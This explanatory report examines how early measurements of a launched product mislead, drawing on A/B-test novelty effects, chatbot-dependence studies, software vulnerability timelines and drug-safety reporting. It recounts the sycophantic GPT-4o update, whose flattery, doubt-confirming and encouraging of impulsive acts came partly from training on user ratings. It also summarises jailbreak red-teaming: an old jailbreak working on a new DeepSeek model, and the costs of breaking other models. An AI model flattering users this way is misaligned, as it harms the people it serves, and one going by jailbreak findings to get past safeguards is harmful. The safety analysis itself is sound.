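### Novelty and primacy effects in software tests

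Software companies have studied how reactions to a new feature change as people get used to it. In a novelty effect, people want to use the feature because it is new, and that desire fades over time. In a primacy effect, use grows as people adopt the feature. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) treats both as kinds of "user-learning" and describes a way to estimate them.

One of their examples comes from Microsoft's news site, msn.com. In an A/B test, Microsoft replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but the gain shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old page, and stopped once they understood the change. Clicks on the neighbouring button also rose, by 27%, perhaps because confused users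 were checking whether other buttons still worked. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more people.

The estimator is a difference-in-differences calculation. The company first assigns users at random to a treatment group, which gets the new feature, and a control group, which doesn't. It then divides the test into periods, such as weeks, and takes each group's average on some measure in each period. Call these averages *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on for the treatment group, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on for the control group. The estimated user-learning by period *t* is:

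(*T*ₜ − *T*₁) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₁)

The first bracket is the change in the treatment group since the start, which includes learning as well as holidays, news events and anything else that affects everyone. The second bracket contains only those shared influences, so subtracting it leaves the learning. If treated users average 14 clicks in week one and 12 in week three, while control users average 10 and then 11, the estimate is (12 − 14) − (11 − 10) = −3. The feature's effect has fallen from 4 extra clicks to 1. A negative estimate here means that early enthusiasm, or early confusion, has faded.

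To forecast the long-term effect, the company repeats the calculation for each period and fits a curve to the results. If the estimates are levelling off, the curve shows where they should settle. Sadeghi and colleagues also use a quicker test. It splits each user's time in the experiment in half, so it can include people who arrived late.

An older method uses many groups and switches them to the new feature one after another, so on any given day some users have had it longer than others. This more directly separates the effect of how long users have had the feature from the effect of the date, but each group is small. In a simulated 14-day test where the true rate of decay was 0.333, the newer method gave an average estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. The older method gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, too imprecise to be useful.

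In a test with about 300,000 users in each group, people who opened an updated Microsoft application saw either a special page about the changes or the regular page with a small notice. The special page reduced views of the regular page by 5.1% in the first three days, 3.1% in the first week and 1.2% in the third week, when the reduction was no longer statistically significant. A decision based on only the first three days would have overestimated the lasting effect.

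The method assumes that outside events affect both groups equally. If the feature itself works differently at weekends or during holidays, the estimate of learning will wrongly include that difference. The method also assumes that one user's experience doesn't influence another's and that users keep the same identifier throughout, which isn't true when people delete the browser cookies that identify them. The biggest obstacle for AI safety is the need for a control group. A company that updates an existing chatbot can keep some users on the old version, but a company launching its first chatbot has no old version to compare it with. Harms are also much rarer than clicks, so even a test of this size might record only a handful.

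Running a test for longer does not necessarily solve the problem, because users drop out. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that people with five days of exposure to the msn.com test were probably the site's most loyal visitors. A graph of the effect by days of exposure therefore compares different people at each point, and could show a trend even if nobody's behaviour changed. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues list this survivorship bias among several reasons for caution about long tests. They also describe how early results can be misleading. If a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but later give up on the service.

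### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and A/B tested it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

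The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings were both a faulty check and part of the cause. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

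Neither account reports how the test users' ratings changed over time, so it isn't clear that there was a novelty effect. People may have gone on enjoying the flattery, in which case approval would be a poor measure of harm no matter how long they had used the model. The episode also counts in favour of early monitoring, since the company found the fault within three days of starting the rollout. It could do so because the model's tone was obvious to anyone who used it. Early monitoring is much less likely to catch a model that is pleasant every day and gradually changes how people live.

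### Harms that need long use

If a harm takes six months of regular use to develop, it will not appear in six weeks of observation, even among two million users. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the best-studied candidate for such a harm, and experiments lasting about a month give some idea of how quickly it might develop.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of the model by adjusting its internal workings, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and keen to form a relationship. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was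 4 points, partly because the warm versions had lost appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more. This is a novelty effect, and the researchers conclude that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more of them to show this pattern.

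A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. A warm model made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship, but it raised that wish by about 6 points among people who used it for four weeks. The effect seems to require repeated use, so a company that surveyed people after their first session would not have found it. The model's relationship-seeking behaviour had no discernible effect on mental or social health over the month.

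*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI collaborated on the study. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chosen to talk for longer. The study had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the study is a weak guide to the effects on people who spend hours.

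In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result from the same experiment. Among participants assigned to daily personal conversations, preference for discussing personal issues with humans fell by 10.3% and preference for discussing them with AI rose by 11.6%. These preferences hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversations themselves probably caused the difference. However, these are stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

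Evidence over a full year is more reassuring but weaker. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with participants in a 2024 experiment in which some people used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Dependence did not measurably rise during those five weeks. A year later, those people did not differ detectably from participants who had carried on as usual. Problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that disrupts their lives, was generally low, and only 7 of 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Those who had sought escape or company from AI a year earlier tended to score higher.

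This result is less reassuring because 35 of the 149 people who finished the original experiment did not answer the follow-up. Those 35 were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. If chatbots do the most harm to vulnerable people, many of the participants most at risk were missing from the follow-up.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, apparently in part because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The second survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to use chatbots rather than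 resulted from using them.

This study is subject to survivorship bias because participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half had used it for over a year. People who left within weeks, whether harmed or bored, could not be included. Heavier users were less likely to answer the second survey, but those who did were more likely than lighter users to still be using chatbots. The researchers corrected for differences they could measure, but this cannot account for the experiences of people who were never in the sample.

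There is good evidence that a few weeks of regular use can change attachment and preferences, but much weaker evidence that these changes lead to serious harm. None of these studies followed a newly launched chatbot's users from their first day through a full year. A low count of dependence cases in the first two months is therefore almost no help in predicting the later rate.

### How behaviour changes with tenure

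Experience can also make people safer, or at least more competent. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Some of this gap arose because the two groups brought different tasks. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points with further controls for model, type of use and country. Claude itself judged which conversations were successful, and success doesn't imply safety, because a person can succeed at something harmful.

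People may check less as they grow more confident. According to an article in The Decoder on Anthropic's research, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. That could make a single mistake more harmful even if mistakes become rarer. On Claude's ordinary chat service, by contrast, long-standing users are less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with the model. Applying the same correction for user tenure to every product would therefore be a mistake.

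Long-standing users may have been more skilled from the start, as Anthropic acknowledges. A company with old logs could check this by taking everyone who joined in the same month and comparing the first few weeks of those who stayed with those of the users who quit. If the people who stayed were already more successful, some of what looks like learning is selection. If they began at the same level as the others and then improved, the case for learning is much stronger.

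## How long misusers take to learn a new system

People who want to misuse a system also get better at it with practice. The best records of how long this takes come from software security, where public databases have recorded the dates of releases and reported flaws for decades.

Reports of ordinary bugs are usually most frequent just after a release and then decline, because users run into the most common ones and the company fixes them. Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, are rarely found by accident. Somebody usually has to look for them, so reports of them often start late and then become more frequent.

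### The honeymoon study

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined whether vulnerabilities follow the same pattern as bugs. It matched 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server software, against more than 30,000 exploitable vulnerabilities made public between January 1999 and January 2008.

For each release, they measured the honeymoon period, the time between the release and the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability. They divided this period by the time between the first vulnerability and the second, and called the result the honeymoon ratio. If the first vulnerability appears 120 days after release and the second 80 days after that, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the first vulnerability took longer to appear after the release than the second took to appear after the first.

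The ratio was above 1 for 431 releases, or 62%. The median was 1.54 for all releases and 1.8 for major ones. The honeymoon lasted from a day to over three years, with a median of 110 days. Someone who counted vulnerabilities for the first three months would therefore have found none in at least half of the releases.

If vulnerabilities surfaced at random and at a constant rate, about half of releases would have a ratio above 1 by chance. The 62% is clearly higher, but the pattern has many exceptions. The share was 50% among releases from 2001 and 49% among those from 2004.

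The published medians are also not quite consistent. The median ratio was 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source releases, so the median for all releases should lie between the two, but the published figure is 1.54. The two groups leave out 21 of the 700 releases, which are probably too few to explain the discrepancy. The typical ratio may therefore be lower than 1.54.

Reused code was associated with shorter honeymoons. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability also affected an earlier version of the product, where it had gone unnoticed. When it affected only the new version, the median ratio was almost twice as high.

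About a fifth of first vulnerabilities were already public when the release shipped, so those releases had no honeymoon. When Clark and colleagues included these releases, the median wait fell from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.0. The ratio of 1.54 applies only to flaws that somebody still had to find, because attackers who already have a working method don't need time to learn the system.

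### Other explanations for the honeymoon

Clark and colleagues conclude that the length of the honeymoon depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the software. The shorter honeymoons for reused code support this, but the comparison of open and closed source fits less well. Open-source code should be easier to learn because anyone can read it, but the median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed-source ones.

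Growing popularity could produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything. New software usually gains users over its first months, which makes it a more attractive target. Suppose each person who searches a program for vulnerabilities has a 1% chance per week of finding one. The chance that at least one person succeeds in a given week is about 10% with 10 people searching and 87% with 200.

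The dates are another problem, because they record when a vulnerability became public. Attackers have good reason to keep their discoveries secret, so real attacks may have started earlier. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the company first and wait for a fix, and this delay inflates the ratio. Suppose researchers find one flaw 80 days after release and another 80 days later, so the true ratio is 1. If each flaw takes 30 days to become public, they appear on days 110 and 190. The first interval grows to 110 days while the second stays at 80, which raises the ratio to about 1.4.

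The researchers also suggest that the first vulnerability could attract other attackers to the product, which would shorten the wait for the second even if the newcomers knew nothing about the software.

These explanations lead to different predictions for a new release. If familiarity matters more, an update to a well-known product should have a short honeymoon. If popularity matters more, the honeymoon should be short for any product that attracts many users on its first day. If the delay is mostly in reporting, there may be no real honeymoon, because attacks are already happening before anyone makes them public.

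### Rapid releases of Firefox

A later study with three of the same researchers had a better comparison. In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks, and each version added about 290,000 lines of code on average. From early 2012 Mozilla also maintained an extended-support version, which received almost nothing but security fixes for a year. If new code is the most dangerous, the six-weekly versions should have had many more vulnerabilities.

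The rapid versions had only slightly more vulnerabilities than the extended ones. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) counted 465 in the rapid versions and 420 in the extended ones over the same period. All but 45 of the 465 affected both, so about 90% were in the older code that the two shared.

The researchers also report that, on average, 97% of the vulnerabilities affecting a rapid version were in code carried over from earlier versions. They take this as further evidence that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code. However, this average counts a vulnerability once for every version it affects, which gives extra weight to old flaws that survived many versions.

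Counting each vulnerability once gives a weaker result. Of the 617 vulnerabilities disclosed after the switch, 16% came from code written for the rapid versions, and 41.5% of those (about 41, or 7% of the total) became public while the version that introduced them was still current. About a tenth of Firefox's code changed with each version, so new code accounted for slightly less than its share of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence against the idea that most vulnerabilities turn up first in new code, but fairly weak evidence for a grace period.

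In the two years before the switch, disclosures averaged 22 every six weeks, and afterwards they averaged 30. The researchers don't consider this a substantial increase, because the numbers varied a lot and most of the vulnerabilities were in older code. As in the first study, they had to use the date of disclosure in place of the date of discovery.

### From disclosure to attack

Recent data cover attacks, but they measure time from when a vulnerability becomes public, not from when the software is released. The security company VulnCheck tracks vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It identified 884 in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and another 495 in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

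This looks like a large acceleration. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) makes it less clear.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
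| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The share exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though fewer of these attacks came before publication and more came soon after it. Much of the fall in the median came from a smaller share of very old vulnerabilities. That share could shrink even if attackers were no faster, because the number of newly published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in six months, which gave attackers more new ones to exploit. Garrity also cautions that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication, so the figures for recent vulnerabilities will grow.

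Other measures produce very different figures. Google's estimate of the average time to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and a provisional −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began before a fix was available. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its entry in the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. All three measures have fallen, but they cover different vulnerabilities and start and stop counting at different points, so no single one should be treated as the definitive time to exploitation.

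### Whether AI has made attackers faster

AI has increased the number of known vulnerabilities. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. But attackers did not seem especially interested in the flaws that AI found. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Attackers also did not exploit the AI-found ones any faster, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

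AI seems to matter more once a flaw is public. Google's researchers counted an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose from 8 a month to 11, while vulnerabilities exploited after a fix was out rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google suggested that AI tools may have helped attackers work from published fixes, but did not establish that they had. In one case, attackers exploited a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. An AI agent had found that flaw, but this doesn't mean that the attackers used AI.

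Later reports describe even shorter delays. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the fix was public, with only a rough idea of what to look for. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from Google that attackers' AI agents were turning published fixes into working attacks with no human involved, which could leave defenders only hours to update. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, so they cannot show how common this has become.

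None of these figures measures the time from release to the first vulnerability, so they don't update the 110-day honeymoon. If attackers were slowed by unfamiliarity with new software, AI agents that can read a large program quickly should have shortened the honeymoon considerably. That is plausible but unmeasured. The 110-day figure comes from releases up to 2007 and shouldn't be used to plan a launch now.

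### Is a new AI model new to misusers?

When an AI company replaces a model, it usually keeps the same accounts, website and programming interface. Misusers keep whatever skills they built on the old model. How long they take to learn the new model depends mostly on whether their ways around the old model's refusals still work.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its refusals. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak developed for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked on the new model without changes. In FAR.AI's tests, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The model resembled the software releases that shipped with a public vulnerability, which had no honeymoon period before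 attackers could exploit them.

Other models have been much harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compared four models and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) below an estimated cost of $14,000. A well-funded group could afford to keep trying beyond that point, but old methods evidently don't work on every new model.

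In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. The time its testers needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase (UKTN, 2025). These figures measure expert working time, not time since release, so a model that takes ten hours to break could still be broken on launch day if an expert starts that morning.

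Unlike most of the software in the honeymoon study, a major new version of a well-known chatbot can attract thousands of people on its first day, including many who want to test its limits. If one of them finds a jailbreak and publishes it, the rest can use it. An invitation-only release delays this, so a lack of jailbreaks during that period is weak evidence about what will happen after the public release.

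### Public jailbreaks and organised misuse

Before a criminal group can make much use of a jailbreak, it has to find a task that the model does well enough to be worth the trouble, fit that task into its operation and get accounts, which free offers make easier. Organised misuse could therefore start much later than the first public jailbreak.

In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own errors probably interfered with it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Six months later, Google described attacks that AI agents carried out by themselves. The two cases may involve different groups, so they don't show that any one group learned this quickly.

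The first case came about three and a half years after ChatGPT launched. That interval is a poor estimate of how long misusers take to learn a new system, because early models were probably not capable enough for the job. A fair measure would run from the release of the model the criminals used to their first misuse of it. No laboratory seems to publish these dates for a series of models.

The order in which cases become public also makes the delay look longer than it is. Researchers who break a model's safeguards usually want credit and publish quickly, while criminals hide what they do. A company must first notice and investigate the misuse, and may then wait for its next threat report to announce it. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts of past zero-day attacks may change as older incidents are discovered. So in a month with several public jailbreaks and no known organised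 misuse, organised misuse may already be happening.

Misusers may also know how to exploit some of a new model's abilities but not others. Suppose the model refuses scam requests no better than its predecessor but, unlike its predecessor, can operate a computer. Scammers who only need text can carry on from the first day, while those who want to exploit the new ability have to learn how. If there are 1,000 text scams every month and misuse of the new ability grows from 5 cases a month to 20 and then to 80, that misuse has grown sixteenfold but the total has risen by only 7%.

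## Evidence from medicines on whether harm reports surge after launch

New users and practised misusers change how much harm a system does. The probability that harm is recorded can also change after a launch, and drug regulators have long experience of this. Many people who work with drug safety data expect reports about a new medicine to surge and then fade, but the evidence for this pattern is much weaker than its reputation. Reports per prescription do seem to start high for some drugs. If AI systems followed the pattern, a company could correct for it by scaling down its launch figures.

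Regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm describes the case to the manufacturer or the regulator, without having to prove the link. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports in its FAERS database. Manufacturers send most of the reports because regulations require it, according to *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017). Of the 2012 reports that manufacturers did not send, 53% came from health professionals and 47% from consumers.

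### The 1984 study behind the Weber effect

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber published an analysis of British reports on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers. Reports about a drug rose until around the end of its second year on the market and then declined. Later writers turned this into a general rule, the Weber effect, and many cited it as a reason to distrust comparisons between new and old drugs.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues point out in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014) that the UK's "Black Triangle" guidelines at the time directed British doctors to pay special attention to adverse reactions during a drug's first two years. Reports peaked at about the end of that period, so the guidelines may have helped to produce the peak. They are probably not the whole explanation, because in 2004 Hartnell and Wilson found the same pattern in American reports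 for the same class of drugs. However, Wallenstein and Fife had found in 2001 that only some of these painkillers followed the pattern.

Weber attributed the decline to doctors reporting fewer mild or trivial reactions. Reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers and blood disorders, stayed fairly constant from year to year. Later summaries often leave out this qualification. If Weber was right, the recording probability fell mainly for minor harms, so a regulator who looked only at serious reports would have seen little change.

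Some researchers now use the term "Weber effect" for almost any rise and fall in reports. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect pattern" in harm reports from 2004 to 2023 for the drug, which reduces bleeding. Those reports were stable until 2009 and peaked in 2019, when the drug had already been in use for decades, so the peak was unrelated to its launch.

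### Tests on newer drugs

The largest test is by Hoffman and colleagues, who examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. They counted the reports that named each drug as the main suspect each quarter for up to four years. On average, reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the next 13.

To look for the decline expected under the Weber effect, they fitted a straight line to each drug's report counts from the eighth quarter to the sixteenth. Only 42 drugs had enough data. Reports fell significantly for only six of these, rose significantly for 14, and showed no statistically significant trend for the other 22.

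This test may have been somewhat biased against finding a decline. A drug needed at least 1,000 reports by the end of 2012 to be included, which favours drugs whose reports kept coming. The number of reports in the whole database also more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, according to Arora and colleagues. A drug with the same number of reports every quarter during that period therefore made up a shrinking share of the total. If overall reporting had stayed constant, some of the level lines might have sloped downwards.

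AdverseEvents, the company behind the study, also had an interest in the result. It sold analysis of FAERS data to insurers, health systems and drug companies, as Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace* describes. It therefore benefited from a finding that the data don't suffer from a well-known bias. It paid for the research and employed four of the five researchers, and all five declared an interest in its stock. The underlying reports are public, however, and other studies support the finding.

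Chhabra, Chen and Weiss followed drugs approved in 2006 for five years and also found that reports did not generally peak in the second year and then decline. Arora and colleagues studied 50,630 reports over five years on 15 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2007. They included reports that named a drug as a secondary suspect, because cancer patients often take several drugs at once. Reports increased in the second year for 13 of the 15 drugs, as expected when more patients start treatment, but peaked that year for only two. Reports on four drugs rose every year. Reports on two others were lowest in the second year, when the Weber effect would predict a peak.

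Arora and colleagues concluded that none of the 15 drugs showed the effect, which is a strict reading. Many people would accept ixabepilone as a match, because reports on it peaked in the second year, fell for two years and then rose slightly in the fifth. Even on a looser definition, only one or two of the 15 drugs would show the effect.

Drugs of the same class can also show different reporting patterns. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* (2003) found that, among these antidepressants, fluvoxamine followed the Weber pattern but fluoxetine, paroxetine and sertraline did not. Reports on fluoxetine peaked in its third year and again in its tenth and twelfth. The researchers suggested that reports peak one or two years after a drug gains approval for a new use. This observation was new and needed further testing, but it makes sense, since a new use brings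 in new patients, as a launch does.

*Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study by Belančić, Mas and colleagues (2025), shows how easily a change in a drug's use can look like the Weber effect. The study analysed reports from 2017 to 2024 on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen, approved in 2017, roughly doubled each year until about 2019 and then fell by 16% a year. Reports on the gene therapy onasemnogene abeparvovec, approved in 2020, and on risdiplam, approved in 2021, showed no significant decline.

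Nusinersen fits the Weber pattern, but it lost its monopoly at about the time its reports began to fall. Patients receive nusinersen by injection into the spinal canal but take risdiplam by mouth, and Belančić and colleagues suggest that patients switched to risdiplam. Fewer patients would produce fewer reports even if doctors remained just as willing to report. Any decline in reports for the two newer drugs also had less time to show, because those drugs launched later.

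The Weber effect therefore does not hold as a general rule about the number of reports. Some drugs follow it, but most do not, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict which ones will.

### Reports per prescription

Most of these studies counted reports without data on how many people took the drugs. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) note in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* that this problem is common in the field. Use of a successful new drug usually grows, so the plateau that Hoffman and colleagues found could hide a large early surge in reporting relative to use.

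An FDA study, *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting* (McAdams, Governale and colleagues, 2008), found such a surge for four blood pressure drugs: losartan, valsartan, irbesartan and candesartan. The raw counts had no clear pattern over time. But per prescription dispensed in the US, serious reports were most frequent in the first year and then fell continually for all four drugs. The same was true of reports that came directly from patients and health professionals. The rate for all reports together also declined, but less steadily.

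Later researchers have interpreted this study differently. Hoffman and colleagues count it as evidence against the Weber effect, while Arora and colleagues describe its adjusted figures as close to a Weber pattern. McAdams and colleagues concluded that the pattern was not the Weber effect, because the rate was highest in the first year instead of peaking at the end of the second. For judging a launch, the exact year of the peak matters less than the first year's rate being higher than later ones.

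The study can't show why the rate fell. Doctors may have lost interest in reporting reactions they had seen before. But patients may also have been harmed less, as the average patient moved past the riskiest first weeks and those who tolerated the drug badly stopped taking it. The fall in serious reports counts against Weber's explanation, since he thought only minor ones dropped off.

Arora and colleagues also calculated reports per thousand units sold for seven of the cancer drugs they studied, and the results were less consistent. The rate fell in the second year for five of the seven, but trends differed after that. Pemetrexed's rate declined throughout the five years, while panitumumab's fell once and then rose for three years in a row.

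These rates are rough because the researchers had no direct count of units. They instead divided American sales revenue by a price published by Canada's Patented Medicine Prices Review Board. If American prices rose faster than Canadian ones, this method would overstate the number of units by more each year, and reports per unit would appear to fall even if the true rate was constant. The prescription data in the FDA study are much better, but they cover only four similar drugs. There is therefore moderate evidence that some drugs attract more reports per prescription in their first year, but no good basis for a standard correction.

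### Japan's six months of intensified vigilance

If extra attention increases reporting, reports should rise during a period of close monitoring. Japan has required such a period for most new drugs as a condition of approval since October 2001. For the first six months of sales, company representatives visit hospitals and clinics about every two to four weeks to collect reports of harm. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) examined reporting during and after the months of visits.

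The researchers used a manufacturer's records of 5,967 adverse reactions to five drugs, from each drug's first two years on the market. The drugs treated cancer, osteoporosis, anaemia, hepatitis and high phosphate levels in kidney patients. The reactions were reported spontaneously, whereas the iguratimod surveillance registered every patient, so the researchers roughly estimated each drug's use from the quantity shipped.

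For three of the five drugs, reports peaked within the first six months, much earlier than the Weber effect would predict. Shipments generally kept increasing, which suggests that reports per patient fell considerably once the visits ended.

The other two drugs show that rules on use also affect the number of reports. Reports on the osteoporosis drug eldecalcitol increased again after about 13 to 15 months. Matsuda and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end, in April 2012, of a restriction that had limited each prescription to a two-week supply. Prescriptions then rose markedly, and reports rose with them.

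Reports also arrived faster during the visits. For all five drugs, the share of reactions reported to the manufacturer within two weeks of onset was higher in the first six months than in the next six. Part of this difference arises because slow reports had not yet arrived in the early months. A reaction reported in a drug's third month cannot have started more than three months earlier, because nobody was taking the drug then, but one reported in the tenth month may have started in the second. The study did not correct for this.

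The most useful finding is that the ratio of serious to non-serious reactions was higher after the first six months for all five drugs. Suppose doctors report 20 serious and 80 minor reactions in the first six months, then 20 serious and 40 minor in the next six. The ratio doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the total falls by 40%, although the number of serious reports hasn't changed. This fits Weber's view that minor reactions are the first to go unreported. A representative who asks about problems every few weeks will hear about rashes and headaches that a busy doctor would not otherwise have reported.

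A real change in the harm could also have raised the ratio, but Matsuda and colleagues argue this is unlikely to be the main reason. Channelling would bring high-risk patients to a new drug early, and doctors would learn to use it more safely over time. Both should make serious reactions more common at the start, but the reports showed the opposite. The argument is good but not conclusive, since some serious reactions take months to develop.

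The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the drugs being new. The ideal comparison would be with similar drugs launched at the same time without the visits, but the researchers could not find suitable ones because Japan required the visits for most new drugs. Drugs launched before October 2001 would have been a poor substitute, because reporting habits and rules changed over the years. All the researchers worked for Chugai, which sold the drugs and whose representatives collected the reports. Using one company's data kept the collection methods fairly consistent, but other companies' representatives may have been more or less thorough.

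### When publicity produces reports

Attention can also return long after a launch. Stimulated reporting is an increase in reports after a safety problem is publicly disclosed, for example in an official warning. Lawsuits and campaigns by patient groups can also increase reports. Notoriety bias is the distortion that results when people report a newly well-known harm more readily than other harms. The attention may also spread to similar products, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls the ripple effect.

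Notoriety bias is a particular problem for disproportionality analysis, the method regulators use when they lack exposure data. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share among other drugs. Suppose 10 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention suicidal thoughts, or 1%, and the share for other drugs is also 1%. If news coverage triples reports of suicidal thoughts for this drug alone, its share rises to 30 out of 1,020, or 2.9%. That is almost three times the share for other drugs, although no more patients have been harmed.

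Several studies of individual drugs have found stimulated reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists examples from the United States, Italy, France, the Netherlands and Australia. In one, FDA researchers described a large increase in reports of severe muscle breakdown among users of statins, which lower cholesterol, after a warning about one statin, cerivastatin. That danger was real, and the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, so a surge after publicity does not prove that the reports are wrong.

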